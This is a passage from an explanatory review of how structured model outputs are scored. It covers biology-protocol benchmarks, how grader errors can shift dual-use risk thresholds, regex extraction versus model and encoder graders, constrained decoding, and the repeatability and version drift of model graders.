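*BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski et al., 2023) gives two reasons why laboratory protocols are difficult to score. Small details can change the result of an experiment, and scores based on shared words or embeddings may miss them. Scientists can also describe the same method correctly in one line or in several paragraphs. An experienced baker might need only "make a plain dough, rest it and bake it hot", while a beginner would need every quantity and time.

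The reference can also be ambiguous. *Biocoder* (2010), which introduced a programming language for protocols, describes a laboratory's instructions for extracting DNA from plants. One step said to "repeat the extraction". In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, most thought this meant going back to step 4, but its author had meant step 3. An evaluator who used that text as a reference could easily mark the correct reading as wrong.

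### Turning protocols into function calls

BioPlanner was an early attempt to score protocols automatically. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 100 biology protocols, averaging 12.5 steps each, from Protocols.io, a website where scientists share their methods. For each protocol, GPT-4 defined a set of functions and rewrote the instructions as calls to them, like the recipe's `mix`, `rest` and `bake`. A program sent the result back to GPT-4 if the code was invalid or a number had no unit.

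A laboratory scientist then checked every line, and left 59 protocols unchanged, edited one to three lines in 24, and edited more than three in the other 17. The most common mistake was a missing unit, which usually wouldn't have stopped a competent scientist. More serious mistakes included missing details and materials whose contents GPT-4 hadn't specified.

The 41 edited protocols averaged 11.8 changed lines. Since 24 of them had at most three, the other 17 must have averaged at least 24 changed lines, although a typical protocol had only about 17 lines of calls. GPT-4 therefore did very well on most protocols and badly on a few.

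The corrected calls became the references. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote their own calls from a title, a short description and the list of functions. For the recipe, a model would get "a plain flatbread" and the function names `mix`, `rest` and `bake`, and would have to work out the order and the values. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare this to a series of multiple-choice questions, because the model picks each step from a fixed list.

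### What each score measured

The researchers scored the functions and their values separately. For the functions, they computed precision and recall, then used Levenshtein distance to compare their order. Each call counted as one symbol, and they divided the distance by the number of calls in the reference.

They scored the values with BLEU and a metric they called SciBERTScore, the average cosine similarity between the model's values and the reference's. SciBERT, an encoder trained on scientific text, converts each value into a single vector.

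The researchers also had GPT-4 compare each output with the reference and choose the one that better fitted the description. These results are without an error-checking loop. In the shuffled versions, they put the list of functions in random order. In the unshuffled versions, the list roughly followed the order of the protocol, which gave the models a strong hint.

| Score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, shuffled | GPT-4, shuffled |
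|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function precision | 93.4% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Function recall | 89.9% | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Edit distance (lower is better) | 0.498 | 0.396 | 0.945 | 0.722 |
| BLEU for values | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| SciBERTScore for values | 82.7 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Grader preferred the output | 35.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

Edit distance was the only reference-based score that clearly separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. The two models chose much the same functions, but GPT-4 put them in an order closer to the reference. Shuffling the list of functions nearly doubled both models' edit distances but lowered precision and recall by a few points at most, so the models had relied heavily on its original order.

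Edit distance over function names does not compare the values, so it would miss the wrong oven temperature in output B. It also counts every change of order as an error, including harmless ones such as weighing two ingredients in the opposite order.

BLEU and SciBERTScore scores for the values barely distinguished the models. BLEU is poorly suited to such short texts because a value like "30 min" contains no 3-grams or 4-grams. SciBERTScore, like other embedding scores, can be high even when a number is wrong.

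The choice of which values to score matters too. O'Donoghue and colleagues scored values only when the model had chosen the right function, to avoid penalising the same mistake twice. In a separate test where the models wrote only the next step, GPT-4 chose the right function 70.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 65.0%, yet GPT-3.5 had slightly higher BLEU and SciBERT scores. Each model's average covers only the steps where it chose the right function, and GPT-4's set may have included harder ones.

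### Mix and MixSubstance

In a third test, the model received a protocol description and a list of functions from several protocols, and had to pick the ones that the described protocol needed. When the extra functions came from random protocols, GPT-4 had a precision of 48.8% and a recall of 49.4%. Precision fell to 32.5% and recall to 39.2% when they came from the most similar protocols.

O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest that some of the answers counted as errors were correct. One protocol might have a function called `Mix` and another an equivalent function called `MixSubstance`, but the scoring program accepted only the one from the original protocol. Similar protocols are more likely to contain such duplicates, which could explain the lower scores. They also contain functions that are close but wrong, so the published figures don't show how many correct answers the program rejected.

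Parsing had moved the problem of harmless variation from the sentences to the function names. A shared list of functions would remove many of the duplicates, but someone would have to write one that covered every protocol.

### GPT-4 as the grader

GPT-4 preferred the model's version to the reference in 36% to 44% of comparisons. Guessing would have given about 50%, so GPT-4 was only slightly better than chance at identifying the reference. O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest that the models' protocols may have been largely correct, so that the versions differed little in quality, or that GPT-4 may have been unable to tell correct protocols from incorrect ones.

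The shuffled results give some support to the second explanation. Shuffling moved GPT-3.5's calls much further from the reference order, but GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's protocols slightly more often after shuffling, at 40.9% instead of 35.6%. With 100 protocols, a five-point rise could easily be chance, but a good grader should have preferred the protocols less often if the new orders had ruined many of them. Many of the new orders may have been harmless.

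The researchers also had GPT-4 design a new protocol from functions in the dataset and carried it out successfully in their laboratory. The successful run is much stronger evidence than a similarity score, but only for that one protocol.

To decide between the two explanations, evaluators need protocols with errors whose locations they already know. Later benchmarks use such errors, but mostly to test question-answering models rather than graders.

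### Planting a mistake

BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail, while ignoring harmless changes. The questions cover 11 laboratory techniques, and a model grades the written answers, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model.

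This is much easier for the grader than comparing two whole protocols. If the planted mistake is an oven temperature of 120 C, "the oven is too cool" is right and "the dough needs more rest" is wrong, however the model phrases them. If the original protocol contains another mistake that nobody noticed, the grader might reject a correct answer.

The models in the Code World Model assessment found few of the mistakes. The best of the four, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25.0%, and Code World Model scored 17.7%.

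*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) also uses planted mistakes. Experts changed a protocol so that it would clearly fail, described the resulting problem, and asked what had caused it. The prompt limits the answer to one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes and could include the right answer just by listing everything that might be wrong.

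In another part of LABBench2, models design complete procedures for assembling DNA. Many designs can be correct, so comparing an answer with one reference would be unfair. Instead, models write their answers in a simple formal language, and a program parses each one and simulates the result. This is the closest equivalent to an execution test for code, but it covers only 14 tasks, all of a kind that a computer can simulate.

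Similar tests don't necessarily give similar results. Ivanov compared BioLP-bench with ProtocolQA, an earlier set of questions about faulty protocols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%) but not on BioLP-bench (7.1% and 17%). Ivanov said that nobody knew the cause, and warned that the tests might not measure what people think they do. The original ProtocolQA was multiple choice, so guessing may have narrowed the gap between the models. A grading error could also have affected the results, but we can't tell from the four percentages alone.

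### Comparing whole steps

Planted mistakes are useful for testing whether a model can spot errors, but not for scoring a protocol it has written from scratch. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark built from 26,933 protocols, with separate tasks for writing protocols, ordering steps and finding errors.

They warn that a written protocol can share many words with the reference and still omit a key step or contain an unsafe value. They therefore report BLEU alongside two measures based on embeddings:

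```
step recall    = reference steps with a close match in the output
                 / steps in the reference

step precision = output steps with a close match in the reference
                 / steps in the output
```

Two steps match closely if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The researchers chose this threshold after testing how well different values separated related steps from unrelated ones.

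This approach detects missing steps well. A recipe without the baking step would have a step recall of 2/3, assuming neither remaining step resembled `bake`. The approach also handles different levels of detail fairly well, since one long step in the output can match two shorter ones in the reference.

It doesn't help with the recipe's other errors. Every step in output C is identical to one in the reference, so both measures give it a perfect score even though the steps are in the wrong order. Output B would probably get a perfect score too, because two baking instructions that differ only in temperature are likely to have a similarity well above 0.7. The measures therefore address the researchers' concern about missing steps, but not the one about unsafe values.

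BioProBench tests order in a separate task, where models put shuffled steps back in sequence. The best model got the whole sequence right 51.8% of the time, but the highest Kendall correlation was 0.81, so about 90% of the pairs of steps were in the right order. Swapping two neighbouring steps in a ten-step protocol would fail the exact match but lower the Kendall correlation only to 0.96. Evaluators need both figures, because one swap may be harmless or may ruin the experiment.

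### When a checker misses the wrong step

BioProBench's error-finding task is also relevant to model graders, which have to notice the same kinds of error. Ten models judged whether a step was correct, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 65%. When GPT-4-turbo reported an error, it was right 80% of the time, but it found only 16% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 66%, with more false alarms. These models date from 2025 or earlier and, unlike a grader given a reference, they didn't have the correct version to compare with.

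*BioPRM* (2026) tested newer models on protocols with planted errors. GLM-5.3-flash judged 91% of the steps correctly but found only 39% of the wrong steps. Its results imply that only about one step in ten contained an error, so a checker that approved every step would have been right about 90% of the time.

F1 can be misleading as well. For whole protocols, GLM-5.3-flash had an F1 of 56%, while an adapted version of Med-PRM, a checker built for medical reasoning, had 66%. Med-PRM scored higher because it found 99.9% of the faulty protocols, but it also rejected 99.8% of the correct ones, so its verdicts were almost useless. Anyone who tests a protocol grader should therefore report both how many errors it catches and how many correct protocols it rejects.

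### Expert rubrics

Rubrics suit protocols because an answer doesn't have to follow a single reference. In a 2025 RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues had 11 models answer biology questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques, which an automated grader then scored with rubrics.

In preliminary tests, the automated grader matched human experts, but Persaud and colleagues say firm conclusions require a more rigorous study. They also had difficulty writing rubrics that properly handled the order of steps, which is the problem in output C. A rubric might list mixing, resting and baking as three requirements, and output C would meet all of them unless another item covered their order. In later work for RAND, Dev and colleagues compared several ways of applying rubrics.

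LifeSciBench, a 2026 benchmark of expert-level biology tasks, uses rubrics on a larger scale. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that its models write free responses instead of choosing from a list. The benchmark has 750 tasks and 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task, and was reviewed by 453 experts, according to a summary on the website gmagazine.

According to the same summary, GPT-Rosalind, one of the models tested, earned at least half the available credit on 109 tasks that it passed less than 20% of the time. Partial credit and pass rate therefore measure different things. A protocol that meets 24 of 25 criteria may be a good draft, but whether it is safe to follow depends on which criterion it fails.

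### Old scores beside a new grader

*ProtoAct* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) reports most of BioPlanner's scores alongside a newer model grader. Its system turns written protocols into actions for a laboratory robot. People annotated 22 cell-culture protocols, producing 962 function calls, and the researchers used 20 of the protocols to test seven models.

All the protocols share one list of 30 actions, each with fixed fields, which avoids the problem of `Mix` and `MixSubstance`. These are some of the results for the actions:

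| Model | Action F1 | BLEU for values | SciBERTScore for values | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.3 was best at choosing and ordering the actions, while Qwen3-Max was best at filling in the values. The differences are small compared with the variation between protocols. The standard deviation for edit distance was about 0.10 for both models.

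ProtoAct's scores are far better than BioPlanner's, but the tasks aren't comparable. The models in BioPlanner had to plan a protocol from a short description, whereas those in ProtoAct were given the full instructions and could copy many of the values. Copying helps explain why BLEU rose from about 0.12 to above 0.8.

The new grader is GPT-5.3, which scores each protocol from 1 to 5 in half-point steps and explains the score. It receives the original protocol, the model's list of steps and the rules for writing that list, but not the human annotation. GPT-5.3 is also one of the seven models tested, so it may have graded its own output.

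In one sample verdict, the grading model gave Qwen3-Max's output a 3 and listed several faults. The output combined two machine operations in one step, which broke a formatting rule, and left out a step, so it was unclear where a sample came from. This list of faults is much more useful to a developer than an edit distance of 0.13, but the single score combines faults of form with faults that could affect the experiment. Another output got a 4 although it omitted a washing operation, so a high score doesn't guarantee that every step is there.

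The grader scored steps written in ordinary language, while the older scores compared the function calls that a later stage produced from them, so an error in the conversion would affect only the older scores. A checking stage helped by both measures. Adding it improved the grader's scores for most models, and removing it made the edit distance worse for Qwen3-Max. Liu, Gu and colleagues don't report how closely GPT-5.3's scores matched those of human experts, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the grader is accurate.

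They also trained two robot-control models on some of the actions, but even this isn't a clean test of the text. In simulation, with the same instruction, one model took a dish out of an incubator in 66 of 100 attempts and the other in 34. A run may fail because of the robot rather than the text, just as an experiment may fail because of the technician.

### Why grading errors matter for safety decisions

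AI companies use some of these tests to judge whether a model could help someone do dangerous biological work. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a version of ProtocolQA in which GPT-4o grades written answers. The company compares models with the 80th percentile of experts' scores, 54%. Another test uses private protocols and questions written by experts. Its comparison point is 36.4%, which the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls an indicative threshold.

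A grader's mistakes can move a model across such a line. If c is the share of answers that are really correct, m the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the reported score is:

```
reported score = c × (1 − m) + (1 − c) × f
```

Suppose a model answers 35% of the questions correctly and the grader makes a mistake on 5% of both correct and wrong answers. The reported score is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 36.5%, just above the threshold of 36.4%. The score rises because there are more wrong answers to accept than correct ones to reject. If the model got about half the questions right, the two kinds of mistake would largely cancel out. A grader that rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones would instead lower a score of 38% to 34.2%.

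A company could restrict a harmless model if its score is too high, or release a dangerous one if its score is too low. Using the same grader for the experts' answers would help, because some of its errors would affect both sets of scores equally, but it wouldn't correct for a grader that favoured the way models write.

Small tests add more uncertainty. OpenAI compared experts and models on 52 questions, one for each private protocol, so a single changed verdict moves a score by almost two percentage points. A different random sample of questions could move it much further. A score just above or below the threshold is therefore a reason for experts to read the answers.

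The problem may grow as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about current models, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. A grader is also most likely to need expert knowledge on those tasks, so an error rate measured on easy questions may be too low.

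Even accurate grading wouldn't show what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to language models that had done well on biology benchmarks and others with only the internet. In the group with model access, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

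## What parsing costs and how far a model grader removes it

The most visible drawback of parsing is the labour it requires. O'Donoghue and colleagues needed a scientist to check every line of their function calls. A parser can also miss correct answers in the text, and it can produce scores that mix a model's ability with how well it follows a format. Supporters of model grading hope to avoid all three problems.

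### Writing and maintaining the rules

Many evaluators find answers with regular expressions (regexes), patterns that a program searches for in text. For a multiple-choice question, a regex might look for "answer:" followed by a letter. One pattern is rarely enough. The scoring program in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five patterns in turn and then a fallback. It also has GPT-4o mini extract the letter from every response, and uses the regex result only when the model returns nothing.

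*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European language model, attributes the growing number of patterns to differences in how models format their answers, such as putting them in bold or in a box. It describes designing the best regex for each model as "substantial and tedious work". Each new model can format answers in new ways and so require more patterns.

Parsing rules sometimes need little attention. *ABCD* (2026) reports that, for most models, about 98% of answers to a multiple-choice test followed the requested format, so the main patterns could extract them. But those answers were single letters, while even the short recipe has five fields and ordered steps.

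### How extraction rules misjudge answers

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors that parsing causes across 36 open models and 15 sets of questions. The questions were multiple choice, mathematics, or reading tasks that required finding an answer in a passage. The prompt told each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. A regex searched for that phrase, and a program compared the text after it with the reference, using exact matching for multiple-choice letters, ROUGE for answers from passages and an equation checker for mathematics.

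The researchers used Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a language model from Nvidia, to judge whether each answer was really correct, giving it the question, answer and reference. Eleven people labelled a sample, and their 3,212 labels agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time.

The rules failed in two places. Sometimes the regex found no answer, and sometimes it found a correct one that the comparison then rejected:

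| Model and task | Points lost | Answer not found | Answer found but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, reading | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

In one mathematics answer, a model wrote the required phrase and the correct number, 45, but put it inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The regex extracted the answer, but the comparison marked it wrong. Gemma's reading answers usually followed the format too, but were often too wordy to match the reference.

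These losses differ between models, so they also change the rankings. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B rose six. *EuroLLM-22B* reports a similar reversal on one multiple-choice test, where regex scoring put Gemma-3 27B ahead of Qwen-3 32B, but human judges and a model grader both put Qwen ahead. The two studies share an author, so the second isn't fully independent confirmation.

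Following a format is a useful skill when another program will read the answer, but *EuroLLM-22B* recommends testing it separately so that it doesn't distort a score for knowledge or reasoning.

Output handling can also make one system look much more capable than another that uses the same model. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) ran a contest on linguistic puzzles with tight limits on computing power. The winning entry used the same Qwen model as the organisers' best baseline but scored 19.8 instead of 9.4. They attribute the difference to decoding (how the program picks the model's words) and output handling, but don't separate the effects of the two.

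Asking a model for a format can change its answer as well as its score. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that average accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 43.1% when models were told to reply with only the final answer, and 73.6% when they could show their working first. On one reading task, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.7% when the researchers dropped the format request altogether. A model grader can help because it lets the evaluator stop asking for a format, but it can't recover an answer that the tested model never gave.

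### A small grader trained for the job

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues wanted the flexibility of a model grader without as much computation. They trained EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, on about a million examples, each containing a question, a model's answer, the reference answer and Nemotron's grade. The trained encoder returns the probability that an answer is correct, and a probability above 0.5 counts as a pass.

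This table shows how often each method agreed with Nemotron, averaged over the question sets of each type:

| Method | Multiple choice | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex and comparison rules | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, prompted | 55.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, trained on the same examples | 92.6% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B, prompted | 97.4% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
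| Qwen-3 14B, prompted | 98.0% | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 97.7% | 89.2% | 93.9% |

The encoder roughly matched graders about 60 times its size. Most of its success came from training, since the smallest Qwen model was worse than the regex until it had the same training. The encoder also stayed accurate on question sets excluded from its training data, and on answers from models whose answers it had not been trained on.

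Training took about 20 hours of GPU time. Training on a tenth of the examples, which took about two hours, was enough for multiple choice and mathematics. Grading one answer takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor.

Nemotron produced both the training and test labels, so these figures slightly overstate agreement with people. The encoder's 97.7% on multiple choice corresponds to about 95.3% agreement with people (0.975 × 0.977 + 0.025 × 0.023) if its mistakes are unrelated to Nemotron's. The same correction would lower the other methods' figures too.

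For most of these models, extraction was a smaller problem than the comparison that followed it. In one experiment, the regex was kept and the encoder graded only the outputs in which the regex found nothing. Agreement rose to just 90.5% on multiple choice, 75.2% on reading and 89.9% on mathematics, a much smaller gain than when the encoder graded everything.

The study covers short English answers that are clearly right or wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave code and open-ended writing for future work, and their results don't show whether the encoder would detect one wrong cell in a large table.

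### What a bad parse does to a good metric

Researchers met the same problem before model graders were common. Manning and Schneider (2021), in *Referenceless Parsing-Based Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation*, studied systems that write sentences from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph of linked concepts. They parsed each sentence back into a graph and compared it with the original graph. The two should match if the sentence kept the meaning.

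They tried three automatic parsers on 600 sentences that people had rated for adequacy, meaning how well each sentence expressed its graph. Parser accuracy is the average match, out of 100, on sentences written by people:

| Parser | Parser accuracy | Correlation with adequacy (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| JAMR | 71.1 | 0.36 |
| Lyu and Titov | 76.3 | 0.46 |
| Cai and Lam | 84.9 | 0.49 |
| Cai and Lam, corrected by hand | – | 0.66 |

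Even with the best automatic parser, the metric's correlation was slightly below BLEU's, at 0.52. Changing the formula that compared the graphs made almost no difference. Correcting 406 of the parses by hand raised the correlation to 0.66, which was higher than BLEU's and BERTScore's but lower than BLEURT's 0.69.

Many of the parser's errors came from capitalization. Three of the five systems wrote only in lower case, so "US" became "us" and the parser read it as "we". Human raters gave full marks to another sentence that differed from the reference only in capitalization, but its automatic parse scored 0.22, compared with 0.88 for the corrected parse.

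One author made all the corrections and sometimes consulted the original graph, which may have made the corrected parses more similar to it. So 0.66 is a rough estimate of what better parsing could achieve. The comparison of the three parsers doesn't have this weakness, and it also shows that the metric improves as the parser does.

### Where the parsing goes

A model grader could have read "us" correctly from the context. But model grading still involves parsing, starting with the verdict, because a program has to find the PASS or FAIL in the grader's text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues required their graders to end with "Final answer: True" or "Final answer: False". A required closing phrase had caused trouble in the answers, but it is easier to enforce here because the evaluator controls the grader and needs only two possible verdicts. The trained encoder avoids the problem by returning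 a number.

Some evaluators use a model to extract answers and rules to score them. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, one model rewrites each answer in a standard form before a program scores it. The researchers had GPT-4o check 100 of these extractions. It flagged five, and a person then reviewed those five and ten of the others. One extraction was clearly wrong because the tested model had changed its answer partway through and the extractor missed the change. Another was ambiguous. The researchers put extraction accuracy at 98–99%, but no person checked the other 85 extractions, so the figure assumes that GPT-4o missed no errors among them.

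Long outputs add another step, which is finding the part to grade. Horn and Keuper's test pages contained 4.5 tables on average, and document parsers could split, merge or reorder them. Horn and Keuper therefore match the tables before grading, using Gemini 3 Flash to locate each one in the parser's output and edit distance to recover its exact text.

Gemini could pick the wrong table or overlook one that was there. If it overlooked a table, it would look as though the document parser had left it out. Horn and Keuper inspected matches from all 21 parsers and judged them reliable, but they give no error rate.

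A model grader takes over the hardest part of parsing, which is recognising that two differently written values mean the same thing. Parsing is still needed to find the item and read the grader's verdict, and both steps can fail without any warning in the final score.

### The price of repeated grading

Rules such as TEDS cost almost nothing to run once someone has written them. At April 2026 prices, grading 1,000 pairs of tables cost $0.18 with Gemma-4-31b and $7.60 with Claude Opus 4.6, whose correlation with the human ratings was only slightly higher.

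Locating the tables may cost more than grading them. Horn and Keuper report that grading all 451 tables costs about $0.10, and a full benchmark run for one document parser costs about $1. They don't break down the remaining $0.90, but if most of it went on locating tables, that step cost about $2 per 1,000 tables.

During development, an evaluator may score the same test set after every change to the system. The total is then:

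```
total cost = labour to set up the scoring
             + price per item × number of items × number of runs
```

For a set of 1,000 tables, leaving out the labour and using the estimate of $2 for locating them:

| Runs | Gemma, grading only | Gemma, with locating | Claude, grading only | Claude, with locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.18 | $2.18 | $7.60 | $9.60 |
| 200 | $36 | $436 | $1,520 | $1,920 |
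| 1,000 | $180 | $2,180 | $7,600 | $9,600 |

If a programmer costs $60 an hour, the $436 for 200 runs with the cheap grader would pay for about seven hours of work. Few people could write and maintain a better table metric than TEDS in that time, so the grader is probably the better buy. Grading 1,000 runs with Claude costs as much as 160 hours of programming, and custom rules start to look reasonable. Model grading also takes labour, because somebody has to check the grader against human judgments.

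The price also depends on the length of the grader's reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that letting graders reason before the verdict didn't make them more accurate on short answers. For tables, however, listing the errors first helped most graders, so a one-word verdict may be cheaper but less accurate.

### Constraining the output to a schema

Supporters of parsing can reply that evaluators should prevent format errors instead of using a model grader that tolerates them. One way to do this is constrained decoding, which uses a schema, a formal description of the fields an output must have and the type of value each can hold. At each step, a program checks which tokens the schema allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

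Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and any earlier reasoning must stay the same, and the schema must allow the correct answer. If P is the original probability of that answer, the new probability is:

```
P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₜ)
```

Each Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at one step of the correct answer. No Z can be above 1, so the result can't be below P. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing the correct record and a 40% chance of opening with "Here is your recipe", which the schema forbids. Z₁ is then 0.6, and if every other Z is 1, the chance of a correct record rises to 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

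Part of this gain comes from how Nguyen and colleagues define a correct answer. They count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, even when its meaning is right. A model grader might have accepted some of the recipes that followed the words "Here is your recipe".

In their experiments with open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats. By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

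When the constraint begins may explain some of the disagreement. The proof holds the reasoning fixed, and several of the methods Nguyen and colleagues tested let the model reason freely before the constraint begins. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write out its partial results, and that a rigid schema can force them into fields designed for software. An evaluator can measure the effect of enforcement on a particular model by running the same test with and without it.

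*ExtractBench* (2026) found that the commercial schema modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON Schema standard, and that turning the mode on could lower the share of valid outputs on complex schemas. Singh and colleagues tested enforcement on 115 questions about audio recordings. It raised the share of valid JSON from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The accuracy of the values changed by at most 3.3 points across the three models tested.

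Even perfect enforcement of a schema guarantees only the output's form. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of function calls that satisfied the schema but had the wrong values. One used an allowed option other than the expected one, and another left out an optional argument that the model could have inferred from the request.

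For the recipe, a schema could make output A use the same order and units as the reference. Output B would also satisfy the schema, so a rule would still have to compare the temperatures. This approach works less well for free-text fields, and it doesn't help with outputs that someone else has already produced.

### Letting coding agents write the rules

The other reply is that rules now take less work to write. In ParseBench-2, Doulcet and colleagues had coding agents revise the comparison rules while people reviewed each change. The finished rules are as repeatable as any others and run without a model.

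People still set the severity levels, approved corrections to the reference answers, and read each document parser's lowest-scoring pages in at least three rounds, looking for mistakes in the references and the scoring. Doulcet and colleagues don't report how many hours this took, so nobody can yet compare it with the time needed to write rules by hand or check a model grader.

An agent can also repair only the failures that somebody notices. Agents therefore weaken the argument that rules take too much labour, especially for test sets that evaluators score thousands of times, but a model grader still handles unforeseen wording better than rules do.

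## Can a model grader's verdict be relied on?

Unlike edit distance or TEDS, a model grader can give the same output different scores. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but differences in the systems that run it can still change the result.

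### Grading the same output twice

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on conversations from MT-Bench, with the same prompt and settings. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

More recent studies found better repeatability, though it varies widely. *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual answers written as lists, is the closest to structured output. Kim repeated the scoring of extracted tables, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated a grader's ratings of whether a model's answers showed harmful tendencies.

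| Grader | Task | Runs | Same score in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Comparing chatbot answers | 3 | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Scoring tables | 3 | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Scoring factual lists | 5 | 86–90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rating harmful tendencies | 3 | 94% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because Qwen chose from three verdicts and Gemini gave a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Most of Gemini's disagreements were small, with its highest and lowest scores for the same table 2.6 points apart on average and 25 at most. Gemini and Claude Haiku both ran at a temperature of 0, so that setting doesn't guarantee identical scores.

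Averages over many outputs are much steadier. In *ListQA*, no model's overall score varied by more than 0.0017 across the five runs, because random changes mostly cancel out over 9,045 answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade the same answers ten times. The variation was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

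When a single output matters, the evaluator can grade it several times and take the average. If one grading has reliability r, the average of k gradings has a reliability of:

```
k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 plans for a space mission five times each. A single grading had a reliability of 0.748, and the average of five had a reliability of 0.937, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

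Repeating the grading does much less for accuracy. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's graders checked summaries for factual errors, a majority vote over three runs raised Qwen's balanced accuracy only from 79.4% to 80.6%. Switching off the randomness gave 79.2%. Repeating the grading won't help if the grader misses the oven temperature in output B on every run.

### When the grader itself changes

A company can replace the model behind a grader, and the new version may be stricter or more lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average score shifted by at least 19 points in every pair. It fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A school that changed versions between two years could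 mistake a 133-point drop for a real decline in writing.

Correlation with human ratings doesn't show how strict or lenient a grader is, because raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. All 12 graders had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart on average.

During the study, the provider also withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, so Sunkavalli couldn't use it for the English essays.

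The remedy is to have each new version of the grader score the same set of outputs. Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but the smallest needed about 100. With 100 essays that people had also scored, Sunkavalli could correct each version's average and remove almost all of the false 133-point decline. The correction didn't make individual verdicts reliable. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction, and afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

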